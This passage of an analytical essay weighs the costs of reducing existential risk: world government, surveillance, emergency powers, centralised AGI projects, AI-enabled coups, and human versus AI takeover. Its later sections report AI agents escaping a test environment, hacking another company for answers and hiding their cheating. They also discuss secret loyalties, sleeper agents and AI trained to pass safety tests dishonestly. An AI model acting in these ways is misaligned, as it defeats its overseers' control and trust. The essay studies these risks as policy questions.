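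His argument also fits the break-even rule less neatly than it may seem to. He defines devastation as a disaster at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's people or halving world economic output for more than a decade. Most such disasters might not be existential catastrophes. If the chance of a devastating black ball were 10%, and one in ten of these disasters permanently ruined the future, preventing them all would remove only a 1% existential risk. On long-term grounds, people should then accept no more than a 1% permanent loss to prevent them. They might accept more for their own sake, since the disasters could kill more than a billion people, but that reason is separate from Bostrom's argument from astronomical waste.

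Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. Someone who thinks the hypothesis is 10% likely should value the protection about a tenth as much as someone who is certain of it, but would still bear whatever harm the surveillance did.

### Why tyrannies have ended so far

A 5% loss is mild compared with the harm a world government might do if it became totalitarian. The economist Bryan Caplan considers this possibility in *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones did not last long. Caplan asks whether they were bound to be short-lived or whether this was just luck, and concludes that they could have lasted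 much longer.

Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and their power was most secure when millions of their people were starving. Their systems softened because their successors were no longer willing to accept such loss of life. Succession was therefore the weak point, since a regime had to ensure that each new generation of leaders was as committed as the last.

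Caplan thinks this was so hard mainly because freer countries existed. Senior officials saw that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and lost faith in their own system. A regime could shut out foreign influence, as North Korea has, but it would then fall behind its rivals in wealth and weapons. Under a totalitarian world government, officials would have no better society to compare with their own, and the government could stagnate indefinitely without a foreign army taking advantage. Its subjects would also have nowhere to flee. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* emphasises that this matters even under less extreme governments, because the chance that people will leave gives rulers a reason to treat them well.

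Caplan thinks that better surveillance would help a regime catch dissidents but would probably not help it last longer, because the main threat came from secret sceptics inside the ruling party. He worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could identify those sceptics, and about life-extension technology that could let a leader rule indefinitely. If he is right, global governance would be the more dangerous of Bostrom's two remedies. A country that adopted Bostrom's neck tags would become more oppressive, but its regime would not necessarily be permanent so long as it had free neighbours.

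Caplan gives a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25% if the number falls to one. He admits these are guesses. They also don't show that uniting the world would itself add 25 percentage points, because a world in which countries had united would probably differ from ours in other ways.

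Still, we can put the guesses into the break-even rule. A thousand years without any value would destroy only 0.1% of a million-year future, so a 25% chance of this is an expected loss of about 0.025%, far less than the gain from removing a 1% risk of extinction. But if one in ten of these regimes never ended and destroyed 90% of the future's value, the expected loss would be 25% × 10% × 90%, or about 2.3%, more than twice the gain from the extra safety. Nearly all the expected long-term harm comes from the few regimes that last forever, and we have the least evidence about those from the twentieth century.

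A totalitarian government might not even make people safer. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, partly because people in such systems are afraid to report bad news. Caplan adds that totalitarian governments are in some ways better equipped to deal with disasters they take seriously. But a world government that was set up to defend against bioterrorism and then became totalitarian could easily miss the next danger.

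He accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were really doomed without decisive action. He worries that exaggerated fears could become the reason for uniting the world, but in a 2008 Econlib post he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the idea that crusades against global warming and asteroids would end in totalitarianism. One reader pointed out that asteroid watchers were asking for a few tens of millions of dollars for telescopes and computers, not for a world government.

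### Emergency powers

Caplan's argument is about what might happen over centuries. There is more evidence about how governments use the new powers they take during ordinary crises. Cremer and Kemp draw on this evidence in *Democratising Risk* (2024, first released in 2021) to criticise the study of existential risk. They think the field carries a high "response risk", meaning that measures against a danger may themselves do harm, and that its most influential writers pay too little attention to this.

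Emergency powers let a government set aside normal laws and oversight to protect the existing order. Cremer and Kemp argue that leaders often use them to change that order instead, and that the greater the fear, the more power leaders can justify taking. They call this the "Stomp Reflex". The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It allowed the government to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them and supported a large expansion of surveillance. Emergency rule also helped to end the Roman Republic and the Weimar Republic. Kemp gave a similar warning about the COVID-19 pandemic in a radio interview, saying that rules governments bring in for extraordinary circumstances can quickly become the norm (summarised in *The 'Stomp Reflex'*, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge, 2021).

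The closest precedent for an existential threat is nuclear war. In response, the United States gave the president alone the power to launch a nuclear attack, which the scholar Elaine Scarry calls a "thermonuclear monarchy". It also imposed unprecedented secrecy on its weapons, which Cremer and Kemp doubt did much to stop other countries from building their own. They conclude that the country became less democratic and not necessarily safer. In terms of the break-even rule, the country accepted a loss L for a rise in survival that may have been zero.

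They also cite evidence that, among natural disasters of similar severity, more people die where governments use more emergency powers. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, think the most likely explanation for such a pattern is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. They find that basic rights suffer more where it is easier to declare an emergency. This is good evidence that governments overreach, but it concerns floods and earthquakes, and it doesn't show whether the loss of rights would be permanent. Most of the emergency regimes in the historical examples have ended. The worrying case for longtermists is one that never ends, and a threat of human extinction could give leaders a stronger pretext for emergency powers than any earlier threat.

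Cremer and Kemp think Bostrom's surveillance system would help aspiring autocrats. They know of little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They also observe that the organisations creating the most dangerous technologies, such as powerful states, military industries and large technology firms, are often the ones that would run the surveillance. They would rather stop the dangerous technologies, and point out that countries have done this before. The United States used weather modification as a weapon in Vietnam, but a 1976 treaty seems to have ended further research.

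Governments might need mass surveillance to enforce a ban on something that any graduate student could build at home, and the ban was supposed to make that surveillance unnecessary. The weather treaty, by contrast, restrained a few governments that had little to gain from breaking it. A ban is still worth trying first, and Bostrom agrees that people should avoid some lines of research.

### Who decides how much to give up

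Cremer and Kemp object both to these choices and to who makes them. They call the dominant school the "techno-utopian approach", which combines total utilitarianism, a commitment to the long-term future, and the hope that technology will take us beyond human limits. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of views to which utilitarianism belongs. The field's main research centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires fund much of the work. Yet its members advise governments on risks that affect everyone.

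This doesn't show that their views are false, as Cremer and Kemp acknowledge. But it matters to the break-even rule, because L is partly a moral judgement. MacAskill and Assadi stipulate that less diversity and more authoritarian control would reduce the future's value by 5%. A person who thinks happiness is all that matters might say 1%, and one who thinks a life without political freedom is hardly worth living might say 50%. Experts on viruses can estimate the chance of a pandemic, but they have no special authority on this moral judgement.

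Cremer and Kemp therefore want citizens' assemblies to deliberate on proposed policies and the wider public to approve them. They argue that diverse groups make better judgements than uniform groups of experts, and that voters would never sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny increase in the chance of colonising the galaxy.

They are probably right about the billion people. But democracy is a weaker safeguard against the loss in Strong World Government, because nearly everyone who would bear it hasn't been born. People voting today would get all of this century's extra safety, so they might well approve the government by a large majority. The wish to avoid risk that Cremer and Kemp admire in ordinary citizens would give them a reason to do so. Caplan expects that a world government, if one forms, will begin democratically.

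Some longtermists accept that governments need a limit on what they sacrifice to reduce existential risk. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley point out that one longtermist argument implies that humanity should reduce this risk even if the present generation must make extreme sacrifices. Democratic governments therefore can't base policy on it, they argue. They propose that governments use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which already justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes. This would protect living people from extreme sacrifices. It would do less to protect later generations from a small permanent loss, because the analysis leaves out most of the losses to a long future as well as most of its benefits.

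### Whether existential risk already includes tyranny

Defenders of Maxipok can reply that it already covers this danger, because permanent tyranny is itself an existential catastrophe on most definitions, including Ord's. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats it as a problem that people should work on directly. So if a world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction but have a 5% chance of becoming a permanent and nearly worthless dictatorship, creating it would lower the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 99% to 95%, and anyone applying Maxipok properly would oppose it.

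This is a good reply to Caplan and to the charge that people who worry about existential risk must be indifferent to freedom. It doesn't address Strong World Government, where the loss is certain but too small to count as a catastrophe. In a more realistic case, a world government might have a 0.5% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny and otherwise make the future 3% worse. It would cut total existential risk from 1% to 0.5%, so it would be preferable under Maxipok, but the expected value would fall from 0.99 to about 0.965.

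The uncounted losses can be much larger than 3%. By Ord's standard, a regime that kept 15% of the future's value would not be an existential catastrophe. Someone following maxipok would therefore choose the certainty of that regime over a 1% risk of extinction, although its expected value is less than a sixth as high. Nobody is likely to follow the rule that far, but anyone who refuses is relying on some other principle.

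The usual definitions of existential catastrophe also exclude long tyrannies that eventually end. If a regime ruined 300,000 years of a million-year future and then collapsed, 30% of the future's value would be lost, but the loss would not be permanent in the sense those definitions require. A permanent tyranny does qualify, but maxipok counts it the same as extinction even if it is worse, as Caplan suspects an eternal tyranny might be. Suppose a good future is worth 1 and extinction 0, and a policy replaces a 2% risk of extinction with a 1% risk of a permanent tyranny worth -1. Maxipok favours the policy, but the expected value is 0.98 either way, and if the tyranny were any worse, the policy would lower expected value.

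A defender of Maxipok could count all these losses in proportion to their size. That would give the right answers, but it would replace Maxipok with maximising expected value.

### Expiry dates and other checks

If the harm comes from new institutions being permanent, one solution is to make sure they can end. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends clauses that would require governments to reauthorise major international laws and treaties. A world government with a hundred-year term could protect people during the most dangerous period and then dissolve. Suppose this government would remove a 1% existential risk, but would reduce the future's value by 5% if it became permanent. The plan is then worth adopting if the expiry date has at least an 80% chance of working.

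The expiry date would have to be much more likely to work if the government could become a tyranny. If failure to dissolve meant losing 90% of the future's value, it would have to work about 99% of the time. The history of emergency powers gives little reason to be that confident. A world government's leaders could always say that the danger had not passed, and they might be right. No foreign country could make them leave, and they would have a century to find ways to stay in power.

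Checks that work from the start may therefore be more reliable than a promise to stop later. Bostrom suggests designing a surveillance system so that it can operate only if several independent bodies agree, and so that officials see only the information they need, with names and faces hidden unless an investigation requires them. He thinks there may be no fundamental technical barrier to this, but leaves open how likely people are to achieve it in practice. The checks would depend on the people running them staying independent, and over a long enough period a single party might come to control them all.

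### The risks of weak coordination

A fair comparison would set these plans against a world that may not stay free and peaceful without them. At the height of the Cold War there were about 70,000 nuclear warheads. Both sides understood the danger and could have saved a great deal of money by disarming, yet decades of effort achieved only limited reductions. Bostrom takes this as evidence that governments may fail to cooperate even when the threat is obvious. A new weapon might leave them only days to respond, while negotiating a treaty or building a surveillance system takes years.

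Waiting could also make tyranny more likely. Bostrom imagines that after terrorists had destroyed a few great cities, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Designing a system calmly, with proper safeguards, might prevent people from building a much worse one in a panic. If the careful system has a 2% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, but without it there is a 10% chance of a crisis and a 30% chance that the response to that crisis becomes a permanent tyranny, then building the system reduces the risk from 3% to 2%. With other probabilities it would increase the risk, and nobody knows the right ones.

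Bostrom and Caplan also disagreed about this in correspondence, which Caplan reports in a footnote. Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect against a totalitarian one better than the present system of many countries does, since a country that made a breakthrough in nanotechnology or AI might otherwise subdue the rest. Caplan thought modern communications made it highly implausible that any country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough.

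A world government could also make the surviving future better. It might prevent wars, reduce military spending, increase trade and transfer more money to the poor. If these benefits lasted and outweighed the loss of diversity, L would be negative and there would be no conflict between safety and quality. MacAskill and Assadi don't deny this, because they need only one plausible case in which reducing risk makes the surviving future worse.

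People can often reduce the risk without giving anyone so much power. Bostrom recommends starting with narrower measures, such as monitoring staff in some biological laboratories and having a few closely supervised companies make DNA to order, so that laboratories don't need their own machines. One participant in the forum discussion argued that good enough vaccines or protective equipment would deal with a biological black ball without mass surveillance. These measures also make a world government harder to justify. If they removed half of the 1% risk in Strong World Government, uniting the world could remove only the other half, and would be worth doing only if it reduced the future's value by less than 0.5%.

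## AI safety policy and the concentration of power

Hardly anyone campaigns for a world government to stop bioterrorists, but many people who fear an AI takeover want governments to decide who may build the most powerful AI systems. Some of their proposals would leave very few people in charge of those systems.

One way to make AI takeover less likely is to have fewer developers, since companies that compete may cut corners on safety. Another is to keep a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) secret, so that thieves can't copy them and careless groups can't run the model. Governments could also restrict who may use the best systems, or put all the work into a single state-backed project. Each of these steps removes people who might have monitored those in charge. A project without competitors has no rival experts to notice what it is doing, and secrecy meant to stop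 foreign spies also prevents journalists and legislators from finding out.

Research on making AI systems controllable can also reduce one risk while increasing another. A system that reliably does what its operators want is less likely to take over, but more useful to an operator who wants to seize power. The usual reply is that if nobody can control the systems, power will go to the systems themselves, which is hardly better. That seems right, but it doesn't settle who should control them.

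### One Western project or several

In *Should there be just one Western AGI project?*, Davidson and Hadshar consider the most drastic of these measures, centralising Western AGI development by merging all the projects or closing every one except the leader. Either would need heavy involvement from the US government. They ask how centralising would affect racing, security and power.

A single project would have no Western competitors to race against. Davidson and Hadshar think this benefit could be modest, because governments could regulate several companies instead, and because competition sometimes makes companies more careful. Rivals look for flaws in one another's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell the difference.

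Merging American AI projects could make it easier or harder to slow down for safety. The further ahead the United States is, the more time it can spend on safety before China catches up, so a merged project that moved faster at first might be easier to slow down later. If the American lead is six months and centralising adds three, the project could pause for nine months at the most dangerous point. But if China centralised in response and gained four months, the longest safe pause would be five months, one less than without the merger. China might also try to hold the project back, for example by blockading Taiwan. And a government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it politically harder to pause, however large its lead.

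Merging projects may not speed up progress. One commenter argued that progress depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, debugging and research priorities, and that a single project would probably be run less well than the best of several competitors. One of the two writers tentatively agreed.

A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best security. It would also be a more valuable target, so it might attract more serious attacks, and sooner. The government could give several companies the same protection, or require them to adopt it.

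The effect on power is much clearer. Competing companies have to sell their best systems or lose customers to rivals that do, whereas a single project could keep its best systems to itself. It would also be closer to the government, if only because a president can supervise one project far more easily than five. Its designers could build in checks, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models, or forbidding it to fund political lobbying. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that these checks would hold, because without competitors forcing the project to share its technology, the people in charge could stop sharing it once they were powerful enough.

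They conclude that centralising AI development in a single project is probably net bad because of the power it would concentrate. They hold this view loosely, and are surer that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. They could be wrong if several projects proved impossible to secure, if regulators failed to restrain Western companies, or if China lacked the computing power to respond. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people in the field would. Anyone who puts it higher has more reason to accept a single project.

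Davidson and Hadshar aren't convinced by some people's argument that centralisation is coming anyway, so it would be better to start early and do it well. Rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit. Governments can also work closely with several companies, as they do with defence contractors. The more serious worry is that a company that automated its own research could get so far ahead that nobody could resist it. Regulators might prevent this by making the leader offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power.

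Davidson and Hadshar think that how well either arrangement is designed matters more than the number of projects. A central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share its models with companies that adapt and sell them. Or several companies could keep developing their own models, but need a central body's approval before training much more capable ones.

### Coups that need few people

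One of Davidson and Hadshar's main fears about a single project is a coup. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines this danger in more detail, including how it could arise in established democracies. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom might refuse an order. Caplan thought totalitarian regimes softened when their own officials lost faith in them. AI could remove the need for those officials.

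One of the three risk factors Forethought identifies is that leaders could replace people with AI systems loyal only to those leaders. This could begin without anybody planning a coup. For example, an army under pressure from a foreign rival might deploy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without anyone deciding which takes priority when the two conflict.

Another risk factor is that AI systems could have secret loyalties. A company executive might have a hidden allegiance built into one generation of systems, which could pass it on as they took over designing their successors. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their true goals until they have a chance to act on them, so the idea is more than speculation. The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might be the only people able to use systems that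 surpass every human expert in strategy, weapons development and hacking.

Concentration of power would remain a danger even if researchers solved the alignment problem, because the people in charge could align AI with their own wishes rather than the public's. If researchers fail to solve it and don't notice, a coup might succeed with the help of AI systems that later take power for themselves.

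To guard against AI-assisted coups, Forethought recommends that AI companies train their systems to refuse to help stage one, have independent groups test whether the systems refuse, and search the systems for secret loyalties. Companies should also make security strong enough to stop even senior executives from tampering with a model, tell outsiders what their systems can do, and give several independent groups access to those systems. Forethought recommends that governments require all this, buy military AI from more than one supplier, and make sure that no single person directs enough military AI to stage a coup. It also advises governments to avoid a centralised AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks.

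A leader strong enough to attempt a coup might also be able to remove these safeguards. Forethought accepts this, but points out that no single person could remove them all, and that many leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw an easy opportunity. Powerful people who don't know which of them would win also have a reason to support limits on everyone. This last argument is probably strongest now, because a leader who is already far ahead has less to fear from someone else's coup.

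### The cost of spreading AI more widely

Giving more groups access to the best AI systems makes a coup harder, but it also gives more people the chance to misuse those systems. If a system can help design a weapon that kills millions, any group with unrestricted access might use it for that purpose. Suppose each group has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 0.3% with three groups and about 63% with a thousand.

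People who favour restricting access agree that better defences would help but doubt they would be enough. An attacker needs only one weapon that works, so defenders would have to counter every weapon a superintelligence could easily design. Deterrence and controls on materials have the weaknesses that Bostrom described for black-ball technologies. If weapons became cheap enough, governments might have to inspect every laboratory on Earth, and restricting the AI would be simpler. Mistakes would also be hard to correct, since nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. On this view, some concentration of power is unavoidable, and we should ask how to put a few AI systems under wide political control, perhaps by having a legislature set their priorities.

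The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue almost the opposite in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity did, and people to keep control of it by fairly ordinary means. They think governments would struggle to keep advanced AI in a few hands, because the knowledge spreads and the costs fall. They argue that trying would also make society less resilient, meaning less able to absorb harm and recover. If only a few companies may offer advanced models, many products will depend on the same systems, so one flaw could affect them all. Fewer outsiders could look for such flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen defences where attacks happen. For example, an email provider can filter out fraudulent messages whether or not an AI system wrote them.

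This argument is persuasive for fraud and most cybercrime, where society can learn from each attack, but less so for an engineered pandemic that might kill most people the first time. The expectation of gradual change also looks less secure than it did in 2025. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research. This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who were mainly predicting how quickly people would put AI to use, which can lag well behind its capabilities. But faster improvement leaves less time to build the defences they want.

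A company that sells access to a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but it loses that control if it hands over the weights. Selling rivals the weights of weaker models would therefore disperse power more securely than selling access, because the leader couldn't take them back. For the same reason, nobody could undo the sale if a rival turned out to be dangerous.

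### Weighing one takeover against the other

Suppose a measure makes it less likely that a person or small group takes over the world, but more likely that AI does. Let H be the fall in the chance of human takeover, A the rise in the chance of AI takeover, and R how bad human takeover is as a fraction of how bad AI takeover is. The measure is worth taking when

R × H > A.

Suppose human takeover is a tenth as bad as AI takeover, so that R is 0.1. A measure that lowers the chance of human takeover by five percentage points is then worth taking only if it raises the chance of AI takeover by less than

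0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points.

If the two are equally bad, the limit is five points.

The same rule applies in reverse to a centralised project. If the project lowered the chance of AI takeover by one percentage point and raised the chance of human takeover by four, it would be worthwhile only if R were below a quarter. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that the reduction in AI takeover risk outweighs the danger of concentrated power, but they acknowledge they haven't modelled the trade-off.

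Someone who followed Maxipok strictly might see no trade-off, because a human takeover that destroyed only a tenth of the future's value would not be an existential catastrophe.

To estimate R, we have to say what would happen without either takeover. Let V be the value of the future in that case, and let Vₕ and Vₐ be its value after a human takeover and after an AI takeover. Then

R = (V − Vₕ) ÷ (V − Vₐ).

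A dictator might give everyone on Earth a comfortable and happy life, which would take a tiny fraction of even one galaxy's resources, and waste the rest. Somebody who thinks a common-sense utopia is nearly as good as the future can get might put V at 90% of the value of the best feasible future, Vₕ at 80% and Vₐ at zero, which makes R about 0.11. Somebody who thinks near-best futures are rare, and that reaching one requires a great many people who can reflect and trade, might put V at 10%, Vₕ at 1% and Vₐ at zero, which makes R 0.9. Even if they agreed about everything the dictator would do, the second person would consider preventing human takeover about eight times as important, relative to preventing AI takeover, as the first would.

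R could also be greater than 1. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough note that invites disagreement, Davidson leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour and can watch them far more closely than parents can watch a child. So he expects AI systems to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would.

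A person who seizes the world is probably more ruthless than most, and might be vengeful or sadistic. An AI system that seizes it has shown that its training failed in at least one important way. Davidson thinks this failure might be limited, because developers could give a system decent values but fail to make it accept human control. He also expects that an AI system clever enough to take over would make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler, though a human who took AI advice could avoid them too.

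He also gives reasons on the other side. We know roughly what people want, such as friendship, love and games, but we know much less about what future AI systems will want. The ones that take over could therefore have far worse values than the average system. Developers increasingly train AI by having it complete tasks and scoring the results automatically, which may reward drive and efficiency more than kindness. A system with such goals could fill the universe with something worthless. A ruler who already has everything also has less reason to mistreat people.

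Davidson based his view partly on how honest and cooperative the models of early 2025 were, but the evidence since then is less encouraging. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes a safety exercise that went wrong when more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to find answers to their assignment. They tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. The incident suggests that rewarding AI systems for completing tasks can override the good behaviour that developers teach them, though it doesn't show what such systems would do if they controlled a galaxy.

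A commenter on a forum copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that the question had been a common topic at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and that several people had concluded that human takeover is probably better in expectation. The commenter also thought that readers were treating "might be worse" as "will be worse in expectation". Nobody has direct evidence about either kind of takeover, so it is probably prudent to test any policy against values of R from about 0.1 to somewhat over 1.

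### Whether a coup could prevent an AI takeover

If R is about 0.1, there is a disturbing argument that a human takeover could raise the expected value of the future. Suppose a human takeover would destroy a tenth of the future's value, an AI takeover would destroy all of it, and the chance of an AI takeover is 20%. The future's expected value is then 80% of its potential value. If a dictator seized power and ended the race to build more dangerous AI, it would be 90%.

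One reply is that somebody who seizes power with AI has to trust the AI. Most people would oppose the plan, so the plotters couldn't ask many humans to keep watch over it. If the available systems are misaligned in 20% of cases, the plotters would lose control in those cases, and the expected value would be

80% × 90% = 72%,

which is worse than if nobody had tried. A successful human takeover would then mostly happen in worlds where the AI was safe anyway, so it would replace good futures rather than prevent terrible ones.

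But some of the danger may come from later systems, which a dictator could decide not to build. If half of the 20% risk comes from later systems, the plotters face only a 10% risk and the expected value is 90% × 90%, or 81%, slightly better than leaving things alone. Small changes in the numbers could reverse the conclusion.

There are broader reasons to doubt that coups would make anyone safer. People planning one would have to teach AI systems to conceal their loyalties and pass safety tests dishonestly, which is what safety researchers are trying to prevent. They might also carry out plans they didn't fully understand, on the advice of a system nobody else had checked. A misaligned AI could take advantage of this by offering ambitious people power in return for more influence. And if the winner of the AI race could rule the world, every competitor would have a stronger reason to race.

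### Measures that reduce both risks

If coups and AI takeovers have similar causes, some measures should help against both. For these measures A is negative, so they are worth taking for any value of R, provided their other downsides aren't too large.

Some safety measures can help prevent takeovers both by misaligned AI and by people using AI. An auditor who searches a model for hidden goals might find one that nobody intended or one that an executive put there. Security that prevents people from altering a model's weights also protects against both risks, as long as it applies to insiders. Clear rules about what AI may do in military and government work would leave less room for an ambitious official or a misaligned system to exploit an ambiguous order. If companies have to disclose what their best systems can do and how they use their computing power, outsiders have a better chance of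 noticing preparations for either kind of takeover.

If one company were much more careful than the others and likely to reach superintelligence first, transparency might help a less careful rival catch up. But outsiders who accept this argument must trust one company with enormous power and little supervision, and people who worry about coups think nobody should do that.

A centralised AI project might reduce the risk of AI takeover while making human takeover more likely. People who fear coups should therefore be cautious about opposing one, and people who fear AI takeover should be equally cautious about demanding one.

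### How fear of AI helped start the race

Critics of the AI safety movement say it has already made things worse, because fear of AI catastrophe helped lead to the founding of the companies now racing to build AGI. There is good evidence of a connection. Shane Legg was writing about the danger of human extinction from AI before he co-founded DeepMind. Elon Musk publicly recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014 and helped to found OpenAI the following year. In a 2015 email that became public in a later lawsuit, Sam Altman told Musk that if nobody could stop AI development, it would be better for someone other than Google to get there first. In 2021, a group that had left OpenAI, partly over safety concerns, founded Anthropic. Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known writer on AI risk, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical to the decision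 to start OpenAI.

Altman's email also shows a fear of concentrated power. OpenAI's founders didn't want a single company to control AGI, so they created a competitor. This is a real example of the trade-off in this section, since dispersing power meant adding another company to the race.

Defenders of these companies reply that the race would have happened anyway. By 2012 it was clear that neural networks were commercially promising, and Google and other rich companies were already hiring the best researchers. If so, the founders brought AGI forward by a few years at most. Anthropic also argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the frontier, where they can study the most capable systems and influence what other companies do.

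The trouble with this argument is that any company can use it, including one that wrongly believes it is virtuous. Still, the critics have shown only that fear of AI influenced who started the race and perhaps when. They haven't shown that the race would be slower or safer today without the warnings, since there might be just as many companies, with less concern about the risks.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

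In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to stop the AI race by law. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would prohibit AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The ban would therefore cover both systems that might take over by themselves and systems that a person might use in a coup.

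The bill would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans to this department before developing a system and get its approval before releasing it to the public. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty".

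A ban has an advantage over a single state project in reducing the risk of takeover, because nobody would have a superintelligence to seize power with. But the new department would have a good deal of power. It would decide which companies could release advanced systems, monitor those systems throughout their lives and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A president who wanted control of AI could appoint a loyal head and favour friendly companies. Davidson and Hadshar suggest a similar arrangement, in which a central body approves the work of several developers. The department would need the same protection against abuse by the people giving approval.

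A ban also works only if it applies to everyone who could build the technology. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the United States may need a temporary pause, perhaps for years, and certainly needs an AI agency, but he opposes a permanent ban that only one country adopts. If China kept developing the technology, it might end up with the exclusive access that Forethought fears. The bill would require the government to seek international agreements, but President Trump told the United Nations the same month that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Roll Call also quotes him as saying that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Leaders who believe this, or who hear a rival say it, will find it hard to give up the race.

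A pause in dangerous technology can do more harm than good if it has even a small chance of becoming a ban that humanity never lifts. The American ban, though described as permanent, would not be a lock-in, because a later Congress could repeal it. An international ban would be harder to undo, especially if governments built strong institutions to enforce it. Those institutions would be a better reason to worry about the long-term future than the wording of the American law.

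The bill has some support inside the industry. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes an engineer at Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach". Its head had earlier called for a deal with China that both sides could verify and enforce. The bill has little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress.

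Reason, a libertarian magazine, criticised the bill's scope. Besides superintelligence, the bill would outlaw any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research. Its sponsors said in September that today's models could automate research to build smarter AI, so by their own description the bill would ban systems already in use. This is a fair criticism of the drafting. The bill's breadth also matters for resilience, because the ban would take useful tools away from people who defend computer networks or develop vaccines.

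In November Casar called for a narrower law against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thinks some Republicans might support it. Such a law would target the process most likely to produce a system that nobody can control and to put a single company far ahead of everyone else. If it worked, it would reduce both risks without closing any company or creating a single project. But METR's estimate suggests that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research, so legislators would have to decide how much automation is too much. Inspectors would also have to check what companies do inside their data centres. If they couldn't, a company that secretly broke the law would gain a larger lead than it could have gained without the law, because its law-abiding rivals would have given up recursive self-improvement.

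## Whether survival could carry great suffering forward

MacAskill and Trammell's model assumes that F, the expected value of the future if we survive, is positive. If F is negative, every measure that makes survival more likely does harm in expectation, even if it costs nothing and gives nobody new power. This is the most radical form of the argument that reducing existential risk can make the long-term future worse, because it applies to vaccines and asteroid defences as much as to world governments.

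*Formalizing Extinction Risk Reduction vs. Longtermism*, a short forum post, gives the exact condition. Let P be the chance of survival, Vₛ the expected value of the future if we survive, and Vₑ its expected value if we don't. The expected value of the future is then

P × Vₛ + (1 − P) × Vₑ,

and raising P by a small amount Δ changes it by Δ × (Vₛ − Vₑ). Making survival more likely is therefore good exactly when Vₛ is greater than Vₑ. If space would stay empty without us, Vₑ is about zero, and we need to know only whether Vₛ is positive.

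A future can be very likely to go well and still have a negative expected value. Suppose survivors have a 99% chance of a good future worth 1 and a 1% chance of a terrible one worth −200. The expected value is

99% × 1 − 1% × 200 = −1.01.

If the terrible future is b times as bad as the good one is good, survival has positive expected value only when the chance of the terrible future is below 1 ÷ (1 + b). That limit is 50% if b is 1, 10% if b is 9, and 1% if b is 99.

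A commenter on Forethought's announcement of the Better Futures essays argued that this favours work on the future's quality, since survival might turn out to be bad but a better future is good by definition. MacAskill agreed, but accepted that any particular attempt to improve the future could go wrong. He added that the worlds most in need of saving are probably worse than average, so the futures we save could be bad even if F is positive overall.

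### Where the suffering might come from

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. People who worry about s-risks often expect the suffering to be a by-product, just as the suffering on factory farms is a by-product of the demand for cheap meat.

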